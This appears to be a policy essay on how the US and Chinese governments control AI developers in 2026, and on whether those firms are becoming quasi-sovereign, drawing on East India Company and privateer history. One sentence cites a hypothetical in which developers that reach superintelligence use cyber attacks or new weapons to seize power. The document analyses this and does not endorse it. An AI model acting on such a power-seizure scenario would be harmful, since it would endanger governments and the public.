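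The system's most serious weakness is that it has no published standard. The administration reportedly completed its framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November. A developer therefore cannot be sure what standard its model has to meet, and outsiders cannot tell whether Fable was any safer on 1 July than on 12 June. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration technology adviser, called the process "almost vibes-based" and blamed officials for hiring too few experts beforehand, according to PYMNTS.

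Informal control is also hard to challenge. Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, calls it "a licensing system in disguise", because companies that skip the supposedly voluntary tests will probably face retaliation. It considers this worse than formal licensing because the process is obscure and almost impossible to dispute. In the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic's lawsuit forced the government to produce its four-page memo, which a judge could compare with the evidence. A developer that agrees to delay a model after a telephone call has no comparable document to take to court. It may also not want to sue if it needs the same officials to approve its next model.

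Stratfor warns that such restrictions could slow American developers and help their Chinese competitors. A nineteen-day delay is small compared with the lead of about seven months that Microsoft estimated closed models have over open-weight ones in orchestrating cyber attacks. The restrictions may do more harm by making access to American models less reliable. A foreign bank that builds its software on an American model now has to consider that the US government might withdraw the model overnight, for reasons unrelated to the bank.

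### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and several technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI, and an order issued that day directed federal agencies to use it, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026).

In early December the White House set deadlines for some of the commitments. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies will have to choose their auditors a month before they know exactly what the auditors should check.

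It is too early to say how much the audits will achieve. An outside auditor can find problems that a company's own staff overlook or would rather not report, but a company that selects its own auditor can pick a lenient one. The audits' effect will also depend largely on whether the findings reach the government or the public.

The accord has at least one advantage over the June measures, which is that its deadlines are public. It is less voluntary than it seems. Anthropic agreed to the deadlines while it was still fighting the Pentagon in court, and all six companies had seen what happened to Anthropic's models in June. But developers can also benefit from common rules, since a company that spends money on safety loses less ground if its competitors have to do the same.

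### The request to pause cryptography research

The newest dispute is over research rather than a commercial product. OpenAI and Anthropic told the US government that their models had found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves that a software update is genuine. Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026) summarises a New York Times report from early December 2026 that the NSA had asked both companies to pause this research and to limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency.

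The companies replied on 5 December with a *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They also said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. The statement did not announce a pause or make clear whether the companies had refused the request, accepted part of it or were still negotiating.

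Caution is reasonable because banks, ministries and armies can take years to replace an encryption method, and a spy who has stored their old messages can read them as soon as somebody publishes a way to break it. But the NSA has a conflict of interest in deciding what to keep secret. It protects American communications and also intercepts foreign ones, so it could use a hidden weakness itself. If only the agency and two companies know about a flaw, nobody else can check whether they are keeping it secret to repair it or to exploit it.

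*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026), argues for careful disclosure but against slowing the research. Nobody can assume that a discovery will stay inside one country or a few companies, which is a strong objection to a long pause. If a model in San Francisco can find a weakness, a model in Hangzhou may find it some months later, and its developer would have no reason to tell the NSA. A short pause to warn the people who maintain the affected systems is easier to defend.

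### How China directs its AI companies

China regulates the release of AI products more openly than the United States does. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in effect since August 2023, require a company whose public service could influence opinion to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the internet regulator. The company's products must also uphold "core socialist values". Under a technical standard from February 2024, developers should keep a bank of at least 500 questions that a model should refuse, and show that it refuses at least 95% of those it is tested on.

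The James Madison Institute, an American free-market think tank, argues that officials turned this registration process into licensing, which gives the government a veto over which AI products citizens can use and what content those products can produce. It warns that the US government could do the same, because an administration that controls a developer's access to revenue can demand almost anything in return.

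The comparison between Chinese and American controls is useful but has limits. Chinese officials are mainly concerned with political speech, while the American interventions of June were about security. Anthropic also sued its own country's defence ministry and won in one of two courts, which no Chinese developer could realistically expect to do. Still, American companies cannot read the framework that governs their next releases, while many of the rules for Chinese companies are available to them.

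The Chinese state also has influence as an investor. In January 2025 state-backed investors set up a national AI fund of about 60 billion yuan, and city governments have put money into developers such as Zhipu. State bodies have taken stakes of about 1% in subsidiaries of ByteDance and Alibaba. The ByteDance stake came with a seat on the subsidiary's board. Stakes like these let officials follow a company's decisions from the inside and object to them before they become public.

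Some controls apply to people. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, fearing that they might reveal secrets or be detained by US authorities. According to The Information, some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. The US government has no equivalent way to keep AI researchers in the country, and depends much more on companies' willingness to protect their own knowledge.

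China uses procurement to support its chip industry as well as its AI developers. In 2025 it told data centres that received state money to use Chinese chips. The interests of companies and the state diverge most clearly here, because developers want the best chips they can get. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on chips from the Chinese company Huawei. The training failed repeatedly, which delayed the model's release, and DeepSeek went back to American chips from Nvidia for training and kept Huawei's for running the finished model.

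Chinese developers have more freedom abroad because the 2023 measures do not cover models that a company doesn't offer to the public in mainland China. Many publish open-weight models, which win them users worldwide and help to spread Chinese technology. But Beijing cannot recall a model that people abroad have downloaded, and those users can retrain it to discuss subjects it must avoid in China.

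State control also did not prevent Moonshot and DeepSeek from forwarding Chinese users' sensitive requests to Claude. The Chinese government holds shares in the country's developers and has power over their products, but it apparently failed to notice or stop this leak of its own data to the United States.

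## Whether AI developers are becoming quasi-sovereign

In February 2026 Anthropic publicly refused the Pentagon's terms. In June it withdrew its two most advanced models worldwide because the US government ordered it to. Both events bear on an older argument about whether technology companies are becoming a kind of sovereign.

### Who rules digital space

Ian Bremmer, a political scientist who runs the consultancy Eurasia Group, argued in 2021 that a few very large technology companies had begun to rival states. *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?* summarises his argument that these companies built digital space and write its rules, and that governments increasingly need them to serve their own citizens. Bremmer concludes that the companies have sovereignty there, and that their power will grow as more of life moves online. The main example is their response to the attack on the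 US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Without orders from any government, Facebook and Twitter removed President Trump from their platforms, and Amazon, Apple and Google dropped Parler, a social network that the rioters had used.

The companies acted quickly and on their own, but they acted against an American president and an American business. Their decisions therefore do not meet the second condition of quasi-sovereignty, an effect on a foreign government. Bremmer also credits Microsoft with discovering the SolarWinds intrusion. FireEye discovered it, but this error matters less because FireEye is also a company.

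Stephen Walt, a professor of international relations at Harvard, replied in November 2021 that states would prevail over technology companies. Boston Global Forum's *Big Tech Won't Remake the Global Order* (2021) reproduces part of his reply. Walt argues that states control the legitimate use of force and that companies have limited liability and other privileges because governments grant them. He cites the Chinese company Huawei, which suddenly ran short of chips because a government blocked the sales. He adds that in an emergency people turn to the government, not to the head of Apple. That last point was reasonable in 2021, but three months later a Ukrainian minister appealed to Elon Musk on Twitter for satellite internet.

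Bremmer and Walt disagree less than they seem to. Bremmer accepts that a company's servers, staff and money sit on some state's territory, which gives that state ways to restrain it. Walt's examples show that states can win a confrontation, while Bremmer mostly asks who decides when there is no confrontation. They disagree about whether governments will use their powers, and soon enough to matter. Bradford (2026), in *How technology is reshaping the world order*, gives a reason they might not: governments hesitate to restrain companies they need for economic growth and national security.

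In *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question* (2025), Bremmer revised the argument, which had originally sketched futures in which either companies or states came out on top. He now argues that the result was a mixture. China's government controls its technology companies, while in the United States company power and state power are fusing. Musk spent nearly $300 million to help Trump win the 2024 election and then received wide authority over federal agencies. The two fell out in 2025, so this kind of fusion may depend heavily on personal relationships.

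Bremmer also wrote in 2025 that no government could move fast enough to rein in AI companies. In June 2026 the Commerce Department stopped Anthropic from offering its new models three days after their release, which is good evidence against this. But stopping a product is much easier than writing sensible rules for one, and Bremmer may still be right that governments can't write those rules fast enough.

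Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations in 2026, makes the narrower claim that AI developers are "powerful geopolitical actors in their own right" because they understand their models better than any regulator does. A government could miss a breakthrough, or a weakness in systems it relies on, until a developer reported it. Something like this happened when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed cryptographic weaknesses to Washington. Segal thinks the United States has no stable balance between developers and the state, and cites the Pentagon dispute as proof. Segal thinks China does have one, because the Communist Party is clearly in command. That may overstate the party's control, since Chinese developers sent sensitive government data to Claude.

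### What the East India Company's charters granted

Writers who think that companies can become sovereign often point to the English East India Company, which merchants founded in 1600 to trade with Asia. By 1800 it ruled a fifth of the world, with a larger military force than England's. Srivastava (2022), in *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty*, draws on the records of 16,740 meetings of its managers and shareholders. The company collected its powers over more than a century and a half:

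- Its founding charter let it make laws, punish offenders and license trade with the East Indies.
- From 1661 it could raise its own forces, choose their commanders and make peace with non-Christians.
- In 1669 the Crown gave it Bombay, with "full and absolute Dominion, and Sovereignty" over the port and island.
- From 1677 it could mint money.
- In 1765, after it had conquered Bengal, it obtained the right to collect taxes there from the Mughal emperor.

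No AI developer has any of these powers. The comparison is more useful for showing how the company's view of its own authority changed. Its directors at first treated that authority as a privilege delegated by the Crown, but after the conquest of Bengal they increasingly described it as the company's own right. Bremmer contrasts today's technology companies with the East India Company because the older firm worked through governments, which stayed at least nominally in charge. Srivastava's records suggest that the company became more independent than this implies.

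Parliament got its chance to take back the East India Company's powers when the company ran out of money. In 1773 Parliament bailed it out with £1.5 million and, in exchange, put a governor-general in charge in India, although the company kept a majority on the governor-general's council. An act of 1784 added six commissioners to share control and forbade the company to pursue conquest. Parliament then impeached Warren Hastings, the former governor-general. The House of Lords acquitted him in 1795, but the trial publicised the company's abuses and made further regulation easier. The company stopped trading in 1833, and the British government took over the rule of India in 1858.

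The British government took 85 years to go from its first serious intervention in the East India Company to direct rule of India, partly because of distance. A letter to India and the reply took ten months, during which the company's officers could start and end a war. By contrast, the US government's order to Anthropic arrived late on a Friday, and the models were unavailable by the next morning.

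Washington has less financial leverage over AI developers than it had in the bailout. They get most of their money from investors and customers, so the government can't yet set conditions as a lender. Singh and Reuel (2025), in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, list other ways to put pressure on a developer, including restricting its access to electricity, chips or public computing facilities. They also stress that states and AI companies often make each other stronger, for example when a government subsidises a developer whose models then improve the government's services.

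In an interview with E-International Relations, Srivastava says that large technology companies share the East India Company's global reach and lack of democratic accountability but don't entirely imitate governments. Srivastava expects states to assert "control over AI and control through AI". A state that wants control through AI has a reason to leave its developers fairly strong.

### Why Britain gave up privateers

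*Cybersecurity and Non-State Actors*, Egloff's 2018 Oxford doctoral thesis, compares large technology companies with seventeenth-century trading companies, and some state-linked hackers with privateers, the ships that sailed under letters of marque. Egloff's main point is that closeness to a state varies, and that companies adjust it for different audiences. Apple, for example, fought the US government over access to a dead terrorist's phone, but agreed to store Chinese users' data in China and removed apps there that helped people evade censorship.

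Such resistance isn't always for show. Yahoo challenged an American surveillance order before a secret court, where it couldn't expect any publicity.

Privateers depended on the goodwill of the government that had licensed them, and companies that join Trump's programme against foreign criminals may be in a similar position. Captain William Kidd held an English licence when he seized a ship carrying goods that belonged to a merchant close to the Mughal court. The East India Company then had to protect the Mughal's ships, and it pressed London to prosecute him. Kidd's political backers abandoned him, two French passes central to his defence went missing, and he was hanged as a pirate.

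By 1856 Britain wanted to abolish privateering. Its navy was the largest, so it had little need of private warships, and its huge merchant fleet was a good target for other countries' privateers. States gave up privateering once their navies were strong enough and they stood to lose more from other countries' privateers than they gained from their own. The US government has no frontier model, which puts it closer to a seventeenth-century king who needs private ships than to Britain in 1856. If the analogy holds, the government will bargain with AI developers for as long as it lacks a substitute for them.

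Egloff warns that historical analogies need care, and the one between AI developers and trading companies has limits. Trading companies seized territory by force, and some of their disputes were about who counted as a sovereign, whereas no AI developer disputes that the United States is one.

### How AI developers differ from cloud companies

A cloud company and an AI developer can both refuse a government customer. The table compares what stands behind the refusal.

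| | Cybersecurity and cloud companies | AI developers | Effect on an AI developer's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the system? | The provider owns the data centres; customers own their data and many of the protected computers | The developer owns the model but often runs it in another company's data centres | Strengthens it, though less than it would if the developer owned the buildings |
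| Who sees the operation? | The company sees traffic and malware from many countries, but often not encrypted content | The developer sees most requests and answers, but not those on the Pentagon's own copy | Strengthens it, except against a government with its own copy |
| How many suppliers are there? | A few very large cloud providers and many security companies | A few at the frontier, mainly American and Chinese | Weakens it against Washington, which can turn to a competitor; strengthens it against states that few developers will serve |
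| Where are the assets? | In many countries | Mostly in the United States, which had about 75% of the computing power of the world's AI chip clusters in May 2025, according to Segal | Weakens it against Washington; strengthens it against everyone else |
| Can the state build a substitute? | Often, for storage and office software; hardly, for worldwide telemetry | Not quickly at the frontier, although it can run an open-weight model | Strengthens it |
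| How fast do others catch up? | Slowly, because rivals need buildings, customers and years of records | In about seven months for orchestrating cyber attacks, by Microsoft's estimate of open-weight models | Weakens it |

The last row seems the most important. The longer a ministry keeps its files with one cloud provider, the harder it is to leave, whereas an AI developer's advantage shrinks from the day it releases a model unless it keeps releasing better ones. The Pentagon was an exception, because it could not quickly replace Claude on its classified systems, but a developer generally has the most power over governments in the months when nobody else offers anything as good.

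That lag of months could grow. Segal points out that if AI models learn to improve AI development, followers may never catch up. In *The Great AI Game*, an analysis for the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, Späth (2026) says that open models have consistently closed the gap within months, but that this depends on a contest between companies protecting their models and others copying them. The US government has sided with the developers by acting against distillation. If it succeeds, it will slow Chinese companies and give American developers more power over every government that would otherwise have waited for a cheaper model.

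### Three decisions against the three conditions

Quasi-sovereignty has three conditions: a company makes a decision normally reserved to states, the decision affects a foreign government, and no state ordered it or can readily reverse it. These conditions are easier to apply to particular decisions than to a whole industry.

In September 2025, Microsoft cut off some services to Israel's Unit 8200. The decision clearly affected a foreign government, and no state is known to have ordered it. It is arguable whether states normally reserve such decisions for themselves. Any supplier may drop a customer that breaks its terms, but governments usually decide whether to deny equipment to another country's intelligence service. The decision falls short of quasi-sovereign power mainly because Israel had little need to reverse it. Israel couldn't make Microsoft restore the services, but the unit had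 apparently already moved its recordings.

The AI case is Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview in April 2026, which Fried's *Who Governs the Machine?* recounts for the Hudson Institute. By choosing who could use the model, Anthropic also chose among foreign governments. States normally make such choices through export licences, but no government is known to have made this one.

It is harder to say whether a state could readily have reversed Anthropic's April release. Washington showed in June that it could stop Anthropic from supplying a model, but a foreign ministry that Anthropic had left out needed an order forcing the company to give it access. The Pentagon once threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions but never did so, and nobody knows how quickly that would work. A developer's refusal is therefore probably harder to overturn than its decision to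 sell. The April release comes closer to a quasi-sovereign decision than anything else an AI developer is known to have done, although Washington may have had no objection to it.

The US government's order of 12 June affected governments around the world, but a state gave it, so Anthropic was not acting as a quasi-sovereign. The company did widen the order's effect. Washington had barred only foreigners from using the models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, but Anthropic couldn't check the nationality of all its users, so it switched the models off for Americans too.

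Fried writes that Washington lifted the restrictions after Anthropic reportedly agreed to stronger safeguards and to give the government access to future models before release. If so, Anthropic's period of greatest independence lasted about two months, and it will no longer make a choice like the one in April on its own.

### What the spending figures show

Segal compares about $3.3 billion in federal spending on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year with more than $109 billion in private American investment in AI in 2024, about 33 times as much. The comparison understates the government's role because it excludes military research and counts private investment of every kind, not just research. But these differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap, and private spending has since grown much larger.

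Bego's Chatham House paper *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* (2026) puts infrastructure spending by the largest American cloud companies at over $300 billion in 2025. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend a combined total of up to about $740 billion in 2026, according to figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). Much of this would pay for data centres, so it isn't comparable with Segal's research figure either.

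The figures are good evidence that the US government couldn't quickly build a rival to the leading developers. Congress could fund one, but the government would still need the researchers and chips that the companies already have.

The spending figures are much weaker evidence that developers can defy the state. A company that has spent $100 billion on data centres in Texas can't move them to Singapore when it dislikes a new rule. And the biggest spenders are mostly cloud companies, from which developers such as Anthropic rent computing power, so the spending may be better evidence of Amazon's power than of its customers' power.

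Heavy spending could also make the companies dependent on the state. Bego reports that investors increasingly doubt whether frontier AI will earn the promised returns, and that strategic competition may push governments to keep the market from collapsing. A rescue could give governments influence over the companies, just as Parliament first gained real influence over the East India Company by rescuing it.

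### Independent companies, licensed partners or state projects

Developers could become fully independent of states. Bremmer's 2021 argument allowed for companies displacing governments as the main sovereigns of the digital world. Segal raises a more extreme possibility, that if developers achieve superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that surpasses people in every field, they could launch cyber attacks or design new weapons to seize power. A developer would show independence if it kept selling a model after its home government had ordered it to stop, or gave a foreign government access against Washington's wishes. Nothing like this has happened. Anthropic obeyed the June order, and by taking its dispute with the Pentagon to court, it accepted that judges have authority over it.

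Developers could instead become licensed partners, which remain private but need official approval for their most important decisions. Fried describes a shift in this direction, with Washington treating frontier models as strategic assets under government oversight. Bego sees commercial AI companies becoming part of national defence and calls the trend "patriotic tech". Internationally, *Digital Disintegration* describes "techno-blocs", in which governments and selected companies jointly control important technology and exclude others. If developers are becoming licensed partners, they should routinely wait for clearance, and none should release a model over an official objection. OpenAI's restricted release of GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's reported promise of early access fit this pattern. A tougher test would be a model that the government blocked permanently, at great cost to its developer.

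The fusion of company and state power that Bremmer describes could look like licensing from the outside. The difference is in who gives way when the company and the state want different things, and in 2026 it was mostly the developers who did.

In the third outcome, the state takes over. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would have some form of project to build advanced AI. Singh and Reuel mention compulsory government-controlled data centres as a power that states could use, but do not predict that they will. A government buying control of a developer, or moving the developer's staff and models into a state facility, would be strong evidence for this outcome. The Pentagon's threat to compel Anthropic pointed towards it, but officials then tried to remove the company's products from government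 altogether, which would be odd if the government planned to take the company over.

Licensed partnership looks like the most likely outcome for the next few years. This judgement is based mostly on what one administration did in less than a year, and a court ruling or a new president could change it. It would also be less certain if the gap between the leading developers and everyone else grew from months to years.

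### Smaller states

For most governments, the United States is the only state that could readily reverse an AI developer's decision, and it may not want to help. If a developer closed the accounts of a small country's tax authority during a dispute over digital taxes, Washington could probably get them reopened within days, so the decision would not be quasi-sovereign. But if Washington sided with the developer, the effect on the tax authority would be almost the same as if no state could reverse the decision.

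Segal expects disputes like this, and warns that companies could cut weaker states off from data, computing power or models when they disagree about tax or regulation. No AI developer is known to have done so yet. The East India Company is a precedent for this imbalance between companies and weaker states. It remained stronger than the Indian rulers it dealt with even as Parliament was gaining control of it in London. After the act of 1784, its council in Bengal assured the Maratha ruler Mahadji Shinde that nobody should read the new law as weakening the company's "actual authority".

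Large states can bargain with access to their markets, as China did with Apple. Egloff leaves open whether smaller ones can do the same. A commentary in the Taipei Times (2025) urged them to act together, so that no single government would face most of the American retaliation. That could work for taxes or rules on personal data, where companies stand to lose many customers. It would help less if a group of poor countries wanted early access to a restricted model, since the developer would lose little by refusing.

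Denmark appointed an ambassador to the technology industry in 2017, and the EU's diplomatic service opened an office in Silicon Valley in 2022, according to EUIdeas' *Between retreat and return*. These moves suggest that Denmark and the EU thought they could settle some matters faster with companies in California than with the US government in Washington, though sending diplomats to a company doesn't mean recognising it as a state's equal.

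European governments learned in June 2026 that they also had to worry about the US government. A French government advisory council called the suspension of Anthropic's models "the materialization of the kill switch", Fried reports. Either the developer or the US government can cut off a ministry that depends on an American model. A promise from one doesn't bind the other.

Späth argues that practically no state besides the United States and China can control every part of the technology, from chips to models, and that the others can only choose between forms of "managed dependency". They can use several suppliers and keep an open-weight model running on their own computers. Bego is more hopeful that defence spending and cheaper models will let more countries develop their own AI industries.

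An open-weight model some months behind the frontier is probably good enough for most government work. A tax authority can use one to sort letters, and no foreign company can switch it off. The delay matters more to those defending the authority's network, because an attacker may already have the newer model.
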